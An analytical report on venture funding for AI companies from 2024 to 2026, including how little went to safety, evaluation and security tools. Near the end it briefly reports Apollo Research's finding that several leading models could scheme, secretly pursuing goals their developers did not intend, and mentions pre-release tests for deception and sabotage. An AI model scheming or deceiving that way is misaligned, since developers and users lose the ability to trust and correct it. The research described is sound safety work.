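The companies that investors favoured most in the early boom had mixed results. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) revisited a list of 14 front-runners from early 2024, most of them model developers, and found that nine had stalled and newer companies had overtaken them. Of the ten that had raised the most, three had gone bankrupt, lost their key staff to a larger company or declined sharply. xAI, World Labs and Perplexity had passed many of the early leaders. The valuation of Anysphere, which makes Cursor,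 rose from $2.6 billion to $29.3 billion during 2025.

S&P measured progress with what it calls a crude benchmark, the change in each company's valuation between February 2024 and 2026. A profitable company that didn't need more money would have no new valuation, so it would appear to have stalled. Venture investors also expect many failures, and OpenAI and Anthropic, also on the list, grew enough to make up for many of them. But these 14 companies had already attracted large sums, so the nine disappointments among them suggest that investors were better at identifying a promising field than at picking companies within it.

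These results show that being an early favourite with easy access to capital did not secure a company's position. They provide little direct evidence about safety tools, but a safety startup funded only because its category was fashionable could stall in the same way.

### Whether the thesis or the demand came first

Twenty-four days after launching its first product, TypeSafe AI raised $870 million. Its model, Jev, returns choices, scores and probabilities rather than text, so other software can use the output directly. In an example from AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code then checks whether the customer qualifies and applies the refund limit.

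TypeSafe AI's founders began with their own thesis. In *Composable AI*, they argue that models are already intelligent enough to be very valuable, but developers find them hard to build on. They started the company in 2024 and worked out of public view for two years. DCVC, a venture firm, invested before the launch, when there were no public sales to judge.

The biggest investors arrived after customers did. TypeSafe released Jev in early access on September 15, 2026, and Pan reports that it passed a million users within days. The company was soon discussing a round of $1 billion or more, according to The Information's *Jev Fervor Leads to Talk of Big Valuation Boost*. On October 9, TypeSafe AI announced in *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026) that it had raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. a16z led the round, and Sequoia and DCVC also invested. Co-founder Diogo Almeida credited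 the attention from a viral launch video.

Martin Casado, who joined TypeSafe's board for a16z, said the industry already had a gap that Jev fit, because developers had been trying to do the same thing badly. He also co-wrote a16z's January 2023 essay, but neither that essay nor the other theses from 2022 and 2023 listed a model that makes decisions instead of producing text. A16z had long invested in tools for developers, so a broad thesis may have prepared it to act quickly, while the interest in this particular product followed the product's success.

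TypeSafe says that a third of the Fortune 500 use Jev. It hasn't named them, and "use" could mean anything from a few employees' experiments to a large contract. Still, this was far more evidence of demand than most young companies can offer.

Aditya Naganath, a partner at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, spent months on a thesis that AI agents would work for hours on thousands of tasks at once and would need new infrastructure. He then met Neil Movva, who had reached the same conclusion. Six months after their first conversation, Movva's company, Sail Research, announced $80 million in seed and Series A funding at a $450 million valuation (Fortune, 2026). Naganath's thesis came before the company's public launch, but it may have influenced only which founder he backed, not what Movva built. Investors also have a reason to present their deals as the result of foresight.

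Bek's services thesis also described companies that already existed. Fortune (2026) named several that were following the model, including Legora in law and WithCoverage in insurance. Y Combinator had asked for AI-run agencies in its Spring 2026 list, before Bek's essay appeared. In the Winter 2027 list, its partner Diana Hu cites Jev's popularity while asking for more specialised models. The next founders to build one may be responding to her request, which she made in response to an existing product.

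TypeSafe's experience is encouraging for safety tools that companies can try immediately. If a prompt-injection filter gained a million users in a week, investors would probably call its makers even if no thesis had mentioned security. But an interpretability startup with nothing to launch yet needs an early backer who believes the thesis before there are any customers.

### What workers want automated

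Investors' interests can also be compared with what potential users want. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations which of their tasks they would like an AI agent to do. The survey ran from January to May 2025 and covered 844 tasks that people do on computers, such as analysing a loan applicant's finances. Before rating from 1 to 5 how much they wanted an agent to do a task, workers considered how much they enjoyed it and whether automation might threaten their job. Fifty-two AI experts rated how well current agents could do the same tasks.

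The researchers sorted the tasks into four zones.

| | Agents can do it | Agents can't do it well yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want it automated** | "Green light" | "R&D opportunity" |
| **Workers don't want it automated** | "Red light" | "Low priority" |

Shao and colleagues then used a language model to match Y Combinator companies with tasks, based on the companies' descriptions. One company could match several tasks. Of all the matches, 41.0% were in the "red light" and "low priority" zones, where workers had little desire for automation. They call this a critical mismatch and want more investment in the other two zones.

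The 41.0% figure doesn't establish a mismatch on its own, because it depends on how many tasks the unwanted zones contain. Workers gave 46.1% of tasks an average rating above 3, the middle of the scale. If 3 is also the boundary between the zones, about 54% of tasks were unwanted, and startups choosing tasks at random would have had about 54% of their matches there. Having only 41.0% there would mean that startups leaned slightly towards what workers wanted. But the researchers found no significant difference between the zones in the average number of companies per task, so startups seem to have paid little attention to workers' wishes.

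There is stronger evidence that startups concentrated on a few occupations. Most of the matched tasks belonged to jobs in software development and business analysis. Software quality assurance was among the top five occupations, so startups were hardly neglecting testing, although testing ordinary software is different from testing AI.

The study counts companies rather than dollars, so a tiny startup has the same weight as a giant one. Y Combinator's companies are also only part of the market. Employers usually buy workplace software, and an employer may pay to automate a task its staff would rather keep doing. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, and they rated the agents of early 2025, which are now far out of date. The tasks came from a government database of existing jobs, so they left out new work such as checking AI agents.

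Workers did express a concern that safety tools might address. When asked how they imagined using AI, 28% voiced fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% didn't trust AI's accuracy, abilities or reliability (about one in eight of all workers asked), while 23% feared losing their jobs. Workers who distrust an AI tool may use it less, which gives the company selling it a reason to test it, but they won't necessarily persuade their employer to buy a separate testing product.

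### When investors agree

In September 2025, Peter Walker, who runs the data team at Carta, a company that manages startups' share records, wrote that venture investors all seemed to share one thesis. He wasn't sure he had ever seen such concentration on a single theme (Walker, 2025, *Every VC Now Has the Same Thesis AI Will Eat Everything*). The newsletter writer Linas later complained more sharply that Sequoia, a16z, Y Combinator and Bessemer, another venture firm, had published versions of the services thesis so similar that most readers wouldn't notice if someone swapped the logos.

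Walker allows that investors might agree because they are right, in which case AI would transform almost every kind of software and some hardware. He also suggests that the AI label may soon stop meaning much, because every software company will use AI. A fund that avoided AI just to be different would then be avoiding nearly the whole software market.

Agreement among investors is stronger evidence for a thesis when they reached their views separately. Suppose a thesis is as likely to be right as wrong, and each of four funds judges such questions correctly 70% of the time. If all four independently support it, the chance that it is right rises to about 97%. If three of them copied the first, the chance is 70%. Real funds are somewhere in between, since they read each other's essays, talk to the same founders and often invest in the same companies. Sequoia, for example, joined the TypeSafe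 and Sail Research rounds, each led by another firm.

"AI will eat everything" is also too broad to explain which AI products get built, because it would justify funding both a chatbot and the company that tests it. The services thesis is narrower and could influence those choices more, because a startup that fits it faces less financing risk.

The same thesis could also create demand for evaluation. A law firm that uses an AI drafting tool remains responsible for the contract, but a company that sells the finished contract is itself responsible for mistakes. This gives the company a strong reason to test its AI, though it may build the tests in-house.

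## Where AI investment went, by category and by investor

AI companies received 61% of the world's venture capital in 2025, about twice their share in 2022. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, they raised $258.7 billion of the $427.1 billion total. Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026), in *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor*, found that AI companies took 86% of US venture investment in the first half of 2026. The newsletter writer Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, gives 82.7% for the first nine months.

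| Place and period | All venture investment | AI companies | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2025 (OECD) | $427.1 billion | $258.7 billion | 61% |
| US, 2024 (Stanford and colleagues) | $215.2 billion | $115.8 billion | 54% |
| US, 2025 (Stanford and colleagues) | $319.2 billion | $209.0 billion | 65% |
| US, January to June 2026 (Stanford and colleagues) | $412.7 billion | $355.9 billion | 86% |
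| US, January to September 2026 (Dominguez) | $515.8 billion | about $427 billion | 83% |

The last two rows imply that AI's share fell to about 69% between July and September, although revisions to the earlier data could explain some of the drop. Worldwide venture investment also fell during the year, from $332.9 billion in the first quarter to $227.4 billion in the second (KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026*, 2026) and $170.9 billion in the third (KPMG's *Venture Pulse*, 2026).

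Data providers disagree about the totals and about how unusual 2025 was. PitchBook counted $512 billion of venture investment worldwide in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026), 20% more than the OECD, which uses data from another provider, Preqin. The OECD identifies AI companies partly by keywords in their descriptions, so a delivery company that advertises its AI might be counted as one. In the OECD's data, AI investment in 2025 only just regained its 2021 level after falling by half, while in PitchBook's US data it was 72% above its 2021 level.

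### A few very large rounds

Five deals accounted for $195.6 billion of US venture investment in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook (2026). That was 73% of the $267.2 billion total in GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026). OpenAI alone raised $122 billion. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second quarter, though Stanford and colleagues point out that investors had already committed $15 billion of it.

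In the OECD's data for 2025, the median AI deal was $5 million, but a few very large rounds pulled the average up to $35.8 million. The five largest deals made up about a quarter of the money invested.

These rounds seem to have mostly added to ordinary venture investment rather than replaced it. Deals under $100 million, in AI and every other field, fell from 43.8% of US venture dollars in 2024 to 12.5% in the first half of 2026. But the yearly amount invested in them hardly changed, at about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026. A safety startup looking for $10 million was probably competing with other small startups rather than with OpenAI.

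### Developers, infrastructure and applications

The table collects the closest figures available because no single source divides AI investment between frontier developers, infrastructure, applications and safety tools. The figures cover different periods, and some overlap, so adding the rows would count some money twice. The applications figure comes from *Emerging Tech Indicator* (Riccio, 2026), a PitchBook report on the early-stage deals of 15 leading venture firms. The generative AI figure comes from S&P Global data reported by Struta (2025).

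| Category | Period | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | First half of 2026 | $187 billion | OpenAI's and Anthropic's largest rounds only |
| Infrastructure | 2025 | $109.3 billion | Companies in the OECD's "IT infrastructure and hosting" group |
| Generative AI | First nine months of 2025 | $73.6 billion | Makers of applications, plus large model developers |
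| Applications | Last quarter of 2025 | $1.7 billion | AI products for particular industries, in early-stage deals by 15 venture firms |
| Safety tools | 2025 | $0.5 billion to $0.9 billion | Three counts with different rules |

OpenAI and Anthropic took about 53% of US AI investment in the first half of 2026, if PitchBook counted both of their rounds in full. Investment in infrastructure more than doubled, from $47.4 billion in 2024 to $109.3 billion in 2025, or 42% of the OECD's AI total.

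The boundary between developers and infrastructure is unreliable. The OECD counted only $35.3 billion for generative AI companies in all of 2025, less than half of what Struta reported for the first nine months. The OECD probably put some large model developers in other groups, perhaps including infrastructure. Taken literally, its categories make generative AI look like a minor part of the boom.

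In the last quarter of 2025, the 15 firms in Riccio's report made 63 early-stage deals in AI applications for particular industries, such as accounting software and medical chatbots. They made 53 in general-purpose AI, including new model developers, for $5.3 billion. Applications accounted for more than half of the firms' AI deals but only about a quarter of the money. PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) found that general-purpose platforms also received far more money across the wider US market, although the number of deals in industry-specific applications grew faster.

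The number of deals may be a better guide to the mix of products than the amount invested. A $2 billion round for one model developer pays for far more computing than 63 application startups could use, but the startups will each try a different product.

### What the safety tallies include

The best-documented count of investment in safety tools comes from New Market Pitch, which sells market research to founders and investors. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) found 25 rounds worth $626 million in 2025. The count includes share sales of at least $300,000 by companies whose main business is measuring, reducing or governing the risks of AI systems, and leaves out rounds of undisclosed size. The total is about 0.3% of the more than $200 billion that AI companies raised that year by S&P Global's count.

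Paladin Capital Group, a venture firm, reported a larger figure in *Safety Tech Market Value Exceeded $1 Billion in 2025*, which announced a study the firm had commissioned. The study counted $1.1 billion for "safety tech", which also includes online age checks and content moderation. "AI Safety, Security and Assurance" accounted for $927 million of that, or about 0.5% of S&P Global's total.

Paladin's broader category covers risks from generative AI, model security, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and "opportunities to build safer models", which could include some companies that train models. The announcement doesn't list the companies, so readers can't use it to check how much of the extra $301 million went to tools. Paladin invests in cybersecurity and AI, so it has a reason to want the category to look large.

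New Market Pitch names the companies it counts, but its publications give different figures. *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* (2026) lists 28 deals for 2025, totalling $544 million. That is three more deals but $82 million less than in New Market Pitch's other count. The list contains no company that specialises in interpretability, while the other count includes about $100 million in 2025 for "model robustness", a category that includes interpretability.

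It is also doubtful whether two of the deals belong on the list. Airia, whose software helps companies run and control AI agents, got its $100 million from its own co-founder, so no outside investor chose it. GetReal Security, which raised $17.5 million, detects deepfakes, which protects people from AI-generated content rather than securing AI systems. Without these two companies, the list totals $426 million.

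The table shows how the choice of count and of total affects the share.

| Investment counted as safety, 2025 | Share of S&P Global's $200 billion | Share of the OECD's $258.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $426 million (New Market Pitch's list without Airia and GetReal) | 0.21% | 0.16% |
| $544 million (the full list) | 0.27% | 0.21% |
| $626 million (New Market Pitch's other count) | 0.31% | 0.24% |
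| $927 million (Paladin) | 0.46% | 0.36% |

Between $1.60 and $4.60 of every $1,000 invested in AI companies went to safety tools. The true figure could be higher, since all the counts may miss small or undisclosed rounds. But investment in safety tools would reach 1% of S&P Global's total only if the largest count missed more than half of it.

The giant rounds only partly explain safety's small share of AI investment. The OECD found that deals over $100 million made up 73% of AI investment in 2025, which leaves about $70 billion in smaller deals. The safety deals on New Market Pitch's list equal 0.8% of that amount, or 0.5% without the two $100 million rounds. Safety's share is similarly small by number of deals. PitchBook recorded 6,827 AI deals in the United States in 2025, and the 28 safety deals, a few of them in other countries, equal about 0.4% of that number.

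### Whether Anthropic counts

Anthropic, which describes itself as a safety company, raised $13 billion in a single round in the third quarter of 2025, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q3 2025* (2025). Counting that round as safety investment, along with the $626 million, would raise the safety share of S&P Global's total from 0.3% to 6.8%. In 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round, almost 150 times the total investment in safety tools that New Market Pitch counted through May.

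For the question of whether safety tools found investors, Anthropic belongs with the frontier developers because most of its funding, like OpenAI's, pays for training and running models. Anthropic does a lot of safety research, and some of its investors may have chosen it for that reason, but its funding doesn't provide an independent check that an airline could buy for its chatbot. Safe Superintelligence, a younger developer that raised $2 billion in 2025, also belongs with the frontier developers. That round was more than three times the $626 million total, so sorting companies by name would give a very misleading result.

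A third option is to count only what developers spend on safety themselves. If Anthropic spent 5% of its $13 billion round on safety research, the total would be $650 million, slightly more than the year's investment in independent safety tools. The 5% is an illustration, taken from the share of computing assumed for safety research in Gan's model of a frontier developer. At that rate, developers could do a great deal of safety work without creating a market for outside suppliers.

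### Growth since 2024

Investment in safety tools has grown quickly, but only about as fast as AI investment overall, and far more slowly in 2026. The table compares New Market Pitch's worldwide count of safety rounds with Stanford and colleagues' total for AI in the US alone, which makes safety's shares somewhat too high but should affect the trend less.

| Period | Safety tools | Rounds | US AI investment | Ratio |
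|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $369 million | 20 | $115.8 billion | 0.32% |
| 2025 | $626 million | 25 | $209.0 billion | 0.30% |
| 2026, part of the year | $439 million (to May) | 9 | $355.9 billion (to June) | 0.12% |

Safety's share of AI investment fell sharply in 2026, mostly because OpenAI's $122 billion round and Anthropic's $65 billion round enlarged the AI total. Without those two rounds, the share would be 0.26%. The amount invested in safety still rose sharply.

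New Market Pitch reports that safety investment rose more than fourfold between the first five months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, from $96 million to $439 million. The $96 million figure is doubtful because it covers only four rounds, while the company's deal list has six in the first quarter of 2025 alone. On that list, investment rose about 3.4-fold between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, from $79.5 million to $273 million. LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes, raised $150 million of the $273 million.

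Funding has also shifted from new companies to ones that had already raised money. First rounds made up 17 of the 25 deals in 2025 and about 54% of the money. Between January and May 2026, they made up three of nine deals and 9% of the money. This is consistent with investors trying many startups and then putting larger sums into the ones that did best. The shift would also ease financing risk, since a seed investor can now point to safety companies that raised a later round.

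The slowdown from 17 first rounds in a year to three in five months could mean that fewer people are starting safety companies. But three is a very small number, and recent data usually miss some early-stage deals. The OECD warns that small deals in particular often enter the database late.

Funding for evaluation grew most steadily, from $103 million in 2024 to $124 million in 2025 and $153 million by May 2026. Funding for "model robustness" rose from nothing in 2024 to about $100 million in 2025 and $150 million in early 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire raised the entire amount in one round. Funding for standalone guardrail products, which block unsafe requests and answers, fell from $51 million to $21 million and then to nothing. New Market Pitch attributes this fall to companies increasingly selling guardrails as part of a wider monitoring or security product.

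Which kind of tool raised the most depends on the count. In New Market Pitch's deal list, security platforms took $374 million of the $544 million in 2025, or 69%. In its other count, the nine rounds of early 2026 split almost evenly, with $160 million for evaluation and red teaming (testing a system by attacking it), $150 million for interpretability, and $129 million for monitoring and risk management, which includes much of AI security. That split was mostly due to two $150 million rounds. LMArena's made up all but $10 million of the evaluation total, and Goodfire's was the entire interpretability total.

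LMArena's round also illustrates why these totals are a poor measure of public safety work. Developers and their customers want to know which model gives the answers people like best, so a ranking of models has a high private return. An investor's database might list both that ranking and a test for dangerous abilities under evaluation.

### What a small share can and can't show

Safety tools cost much less to build than the models they check, so a 0.3% share doesn't necessarily mean investors neglected them. The average safety round in 2025 was $25 million. Investors would have had to fund 400 such rounds to bring safety tools to 5% of S&P Global's total, and it is far from clear that the world needed 400 more companies selling AI tests and filters that year.

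The safety startups that raised money seem to have raised normal amounts. Their median round in 2025 was $9 million, compared with $5 million for AI companies in general, although New Market Pitch excludes very small rounds, which raises its median. If investors had thought poorly of these companies, they might have offered less. The total is therefore low mainly because few safety companies raised money. Investors may have rejected the others, or few others may have sought funding.

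Ordinary cybersecurity offers a rough comparison for safety-tool funding. The 15 venture firms in Riccio's report put $33.1 billion into early-stage deals in 2025, of which about $1.7 billion, or 5%, went to information security. If safety tools had received the same share of AI investment, they would have raised $10 billion by S&P Global's total. Counting only AI deals of $100 million or less, the figure would be about $3.5 billion. Safety tools actually raised at most a third of that smaller figure, even by Paladin's generous count.

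But a young market could fall well short of 5% without any mistake by investors. Information security is a much older industry. Its customers have had decades to learn what an attack costs, many are legally required to protect their data, and their security budgets cover every computer they own. The two categories also overlap, because some of the $1.7 billion went to companies that secure AI.

A better benchmark would start by comparing safety tools' share of customers' AI spending with security's share of their ordinary software spending. Suppose companies spent $6 on security for every $100 of ordinary software, and 50 cents on safety tools for every $100 of AI. Demand for safety tools would then be low compared with demand for security in ordinary software, whatever investors thought of the tools.

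Sales figures would also allow a direct test of whether investors neglect safety companies. If investors put $8 into AI application companies for each dollar of yearly sales, but only $3 into safety companies that were growing just as fast and had similar costs, the gap would be hard to explain by a lack of customers. If they put in $8 in both cases, safety's small share of investment would reflect its small sales. These dollar figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get because most private companies don't publish their sales. Without them, the 0.3% share could reflect either neglect or small sales.

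The totals also leave out safety spending that isn't funded by a venture round, such as when a cloud provider adds testing to its service, a security company builds its own prompt-injection filter, or a bank assigns ten engineers to check its chatbots. If most customers prefer to get safety in these ways, independent toolmakers will look underfunded even when buyers care a great deal about safety.

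### Who chooses the companies

Most venture funding no longer depends on venture firms alone. In the first half of 2026, $379.4 billion of the $412.7 billion invested in US venture deals went to rounds that included what Stanford and colleagues call nontraditional investors. These include corporations, asset managers and crossover funds, which buy shares in both private and listed companies. But only 16.7% of pre-seed and seed deals included such an investor. Venture firms and their theses still have the most influence at these stages, where a new kind of safety tool would look for its first funding.

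Five firms raised 73.1% of the money that US venture funds collected in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook. Funds raised in the first half of the year averaged $188.1 million, but the median was only $10.8 million. Fund size matters because a company with few customers could repay a small fund but not a large one.

Some large firms have invested in safety tools anyway. On New Market Pitch's list, which runs from January 2025 to March 2026, Lightspeed Venture Partners took part in five of the 33 deals, and a16z and Insight Partners took part in three each. a16z's three were Promptfoo, which tests AI applications for weaknesses; Keycard, which controls what AI agents may access; and LMArena. The firm made these investments even though its January 2023 essay on the generative AI market had left such tools out.

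The number of investors has grown too. About 45 took part in the nine rounds of early 2026, compared with about 14 in the four rounds that New Market Pitch counted a year earlier. The increase from three or four per round to about five suggests that several funds now compete to invest in the best-known safety companies. It is weak evidence about startups that have yet to raise anything.

### Investments that return as cloud spending

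Corporate investors concentrate on the largest deals. They took part in 21.1% of US venture deals in the first half of 2026, the lowest share in a decade, but those deals accounted for 82.6% of the money invested. The 82.6% includes what other investors put into those rounds, so corporations' own contribution was smaller. Stanford and colleagues think many corporations are making fewer investments because they need the cash for their own AI costs.

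A cloud provider that invests in an AI startup often gets part of its money back through spending commitments like those described in the FTC's 2025 staff report. S&P Global describes the arrangement as increasingly common. In early 2024, it was still new for investors to pay for a stake with cloud credits, which a startup can spend only on the provider's computers. By 2026, large technology companies were investing billions in AI startups that immediately spent the money on the investors' services.

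An AI company may commit to spending much more with an investor than the investor invests in it. Amazon's 2026 deal with Anthropic reportedly combined an investment of up to $25 billion with a commitment by Anthropic to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years (Dun, 2026, *Sub-$10M Seeds Fueling Agentic AI Infra for Enterprise Security, Compliance, Search*, a funding digest). On those terms, Anthropic would spend at least $4 with Amazon for every dollar Amazon invested.

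A simple calculation shows how this could change which companies a cloud provider chooses:

gain = value of the stake + profit margin × extra cloud spending − amount invested

Suppose a cloud provider earns a 30% margin on its services and can buy a stake in either of two companies for $100 million. Each stake is worth only $90 million, so a venture fund would refuse both. The first company trains models and would spend $80 million on the provider's cloud. The provider would earn $24 million from that spending, or $14 million overall after losing $10 million on the stake. The second company sells chatbot tests and would spend $5 million, so the provider would earn $1.5 million and lose $8.5 million overall. The provider therefore invests in the model developer and turns down the testing company.

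The advantage disappears if the developer would have bought the same computing from the provider anyway, because the provider gains no extra sales. It also shrinks when computing is scarce. A provider with idle machines can give out $100 million in credits at little cost, but one that is turning customers away gives up nearly $100 million in sales. KPMG reported growing concern in late 2026 that a shortage of infrastructure could limit the industry's growth, so credits may cost providers more than they used to.

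Lenders have a similar reason to favour companies that use a lot of computing. The largest developers now borrow against their AI chips, which a lender can seize and resell if the company fails to repay. S&P Global says developers do this partly because selling more shares has become expensive for existing owners. An interpretability startup with a dozen researchers and rented computers has no comparable collateral.

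All of this suggests that corporate money tilts the industry towards products that need a lot of computing, and the concentration of corporate investors in the largest rounds fits that prediction. But the same pattern would appear even if cloud providers had no such preference, because training a frontier model costs billions and few investors other than large corporations have that much to spend. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would need to compare companies of similar size, age and growth, and check whether cloud providers favoured the heavier users of computing more than ordinary venture funds did.

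Safety tools may also appeal more to other kinds of corporation. The investors in the nine safety rounds of early 2026 included the venture arms of the business software company Salesforce and the chipmakers Samsung and Qualcomm, as well as a fund run by the security company CrowdStrike. A company like CrowdStrike can benefit from a startup that doesn't buy computing from it, either by selling the startup's product to its existing customers or by buying the startup outright if enough of them want the product.

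## Companies that evaluate AI systems

Evaluation companies have raised money every year since 2024, but some kinds of test sell far better than others. Developers have an obvious reason to pay for tests that help them improve or advertise their models. Tests that could stop the release of a finished model seem much harder to sell. If that is why some evaluators struggle to raise money, venture funds are likely to favour those whose tests help improve or sell a product. The table compares organisations with different sources of income.

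| Organisation | What it provides | Who pays | Revenue or grants | Latest known funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Rankings and private tests based on users' votes | Mostly AI developers | Over $100 million a year | $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, October 2026 |
| Braintrust | Software for testing and monitoring AI products | Software companies | Undisclosed | $80 million at an $800 million valuation, February 2026 |
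| Mercor | Experts' tasks and grading for training models | AI developers | About $2 billion a year (estimate) | $10 billion valuation, October 2025 |
| METR | Independent assessments of dangerous abilities | Mostly donors | About $71 million in commitments over six months | No valuation, because it is a nonprofit |

### Arena's free ranking and paid tests

Arena, formerly LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with a formula like the one used to rank chess players:

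chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A model rated 50 points above another should win about 57% of their contests. The votes measure which answers people prefer, and people sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer.

LMArena's ranking is free, and developers routinely cite their Arena rank when they launch a model. In September 2025, the company began selling private evaluations, which it described as detailed analysis based on users' feedback, with samples of the data and an agreed delivery date. Developers can use this analysis to improve their models.

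Arena's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) grew from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, acknowledged that customers pay for what they use rather than by subscription. A few months without big model launches could therefore lower the figure.

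Arena raised a $100 million seed round in May 2025, about a hundred times the usual size of a seed round in the 2010s. It raised another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that a round in October valued the company at $3.1 billion. The University of California's investment office co-led the first two rounds.

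These figures allow a rough version of the test for neglect, which funding totals alone could not. Investors valued Arena at about 57 times its annualised revenue in January and about 31 times in October. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* puts Mercor and Scale AI, which supply training data to developers, at about 20 times revenue when they last raised money. Arena was growing very fast from a small base, which would justify some of the difference, but investors did not discount it for selling evaluation.

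Other rankings show that popularity with developers does not guarantee a company's survival. Yupp, which also asked the public to compare models, raised $33 million and shut down in March 2026. The Next Web concluded that Arena had no direct competitor left, but Design Arena, a smaller company with about ten employees, raised $7.9 million that August. Design Arena also earns most of its money from private evaluations and preference data for AI developers, according to Sacra, and depends on a few large customers.

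Arena's income comes largely from the companies it ranks, so its rules matter. Those rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. Arena usually collects at least 1,000 votes on each model, gives the developer the results privately and then removes the model. Developers can test several versions, withdraw one early and receive conversation data to help them improve their models. Once Arena starts testing a public model, however, nobody can halt the test, and Arena publishes the score.

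These rules allow the kind of repeated private testing that Meta did before releasing Llama 4. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. Those votes correct for luck in the private test, but the developer still benefits from having had several attempts to please Arena's voters.

Critics of this system claimed that a developer could improve its performance on the leaderboard by 112% by using Arena's data. Arena disputed this, saying that the experiment used a separate test of 500 fixed questions, which a language model graded without any human votes. That is a good reason to distrust the 112% figure, but it doesn't show that access to the data gives developers no advantage.

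Alongside its October funding, Arena released an Alignment Index, intended to measure how AI departs from human values in real use. A low score could embarrass a paying customer. Arena can probably take that risk more easily than a new company could, because developers already want its other rankings.

### Braintrust and testing for software teams

Ankur Goyal built internal evaluation tools at two companies, Impira and Figma, before founding Braintrust to sell such tools. Its software records what an AI product does at each step and lets a team check whether a change has made the product worse. Suppose an airline shortens its chatbot's instructions to save money. Its engineers rerun 500 old customer questions, find 12 new cases in which the chatbot quotes the wrong refund, and fix the instructions before any customer sees the errors.

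The airline is happy to pay for this test, even though it delays a release by a day or two, because the wrong refunds would lose the airline money and customers. How hard an evaluation is to sell therefore depends more on whether the buyer would suffer from the problem it finds than on whether it might delay a release.

*Braintrust's series B* (Goyal, 2026) lists Notion, Replit, Cloudflare, Ramp and Dropbox as customers but gives no revenue. Goyal also writes that the record of a single interaction with an AI agent can now take up hundreds of megabytes, so Braintrust had to build its own database. The need for such a database is one reason for a software company to buy an evaluation tool, even if it could write the tests itself.

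The investment firm Iconiq led Braintrust's $80 million round, which valued the company at $800 million (Axios, 2026). New Market Pitch's count of safety investment in early 2026 seems to omit this round, since none of the count's categories fits it. Adding it would raise the total from $439 million to $519 million. A count that leaves out monitoring software can therefore miss a good part of the evaluation market.

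When Braintrust raised its previous round, of $36 million, Latent Space's *Production AI Engineering starts with Evals* counted well over 60 funded startups selling tools to run AI products, covering reliability, security and costs. LangChain, a Braintrust rival, later raised $300 million at a $3 billion valuation. LangChain says more than 7,000 organisations use its LangSmith product to run, test or govern AI agents, according to TrustList's *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation to build out LangSmith*. LangChain also sells tools for building and running agents, so only part of its valuation reflects demand for testing.

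### Test environments that train models

A test environment is a small artificial workplace with a task and a way to grade the result. It might contain a copy of an accounting program, a folder of invoices and a request to find every duplicate payment. A developer can evaluate a model by running the task a few times and recording the score, or train the model by running the task thousands of times and adjusting the model to make successful methods more likely.

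Evaluation work is far more valuable to a developer when it can also be used to train models. A low score shows that a model is bad at finding duplicate payments, but training the model in an environment can make it better at the task. Developers also need a steady supply of harder tasks as their models master the old ones. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

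Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to write tasks and grade models' answers. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June 2026, up from about $500 million in October 2025, when investors valued the company at $10 billion. The Next Web reported that a security breach had complicated Mercor's relationship with Meta and other major customers. Handshake, a careers network for students, moved into the same business, and its annualised revenue from AI training rose from $550 million in January 2026 to almost $1 billion in April.

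Both companies also sell other kinds of human feedback, so their revenue overstates the market for environments. They pay much of that revenue to the specialists. Even so, Mercor's sales were about 20 times Arena's in June 2026. Angelopoulos said Arena competes with Mercor and similar companies "for the same dollar", which suggests that developers treat much of their evaluation spending as part of improving their models.

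This demand doesn't necessarily produce better checks on AI. Tasks no longer make a good test once a developer has used them for training, so a seller would have to keep some back and give up the larger payments it could get by selling them for training. The specialists who could write a good test for dangerous abilities can also earn money writing training tasks.

### METR and Apollo Research

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could become dangerous by acting on their own. One of its best-known measures is a model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a human expert two hours. Developers can advertise a long time horizon as a sign of ability, but it could also be a reason for caution.

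Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal its developers or users didn't intend. In December 2024, it reported that several of the six leading models it tested could scheme when researchers strongly pushed them to pursue a goal. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* also lists its pre-release assessments for OpenAI. The latest, from July 2026, examined strategic deception, scheming and sabotage in GPT-5.6 Sol.

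Developers sometimes invite tests that could delay a release. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. It said it worked with groups including METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, deception, hacking and the planning of biology experiments.

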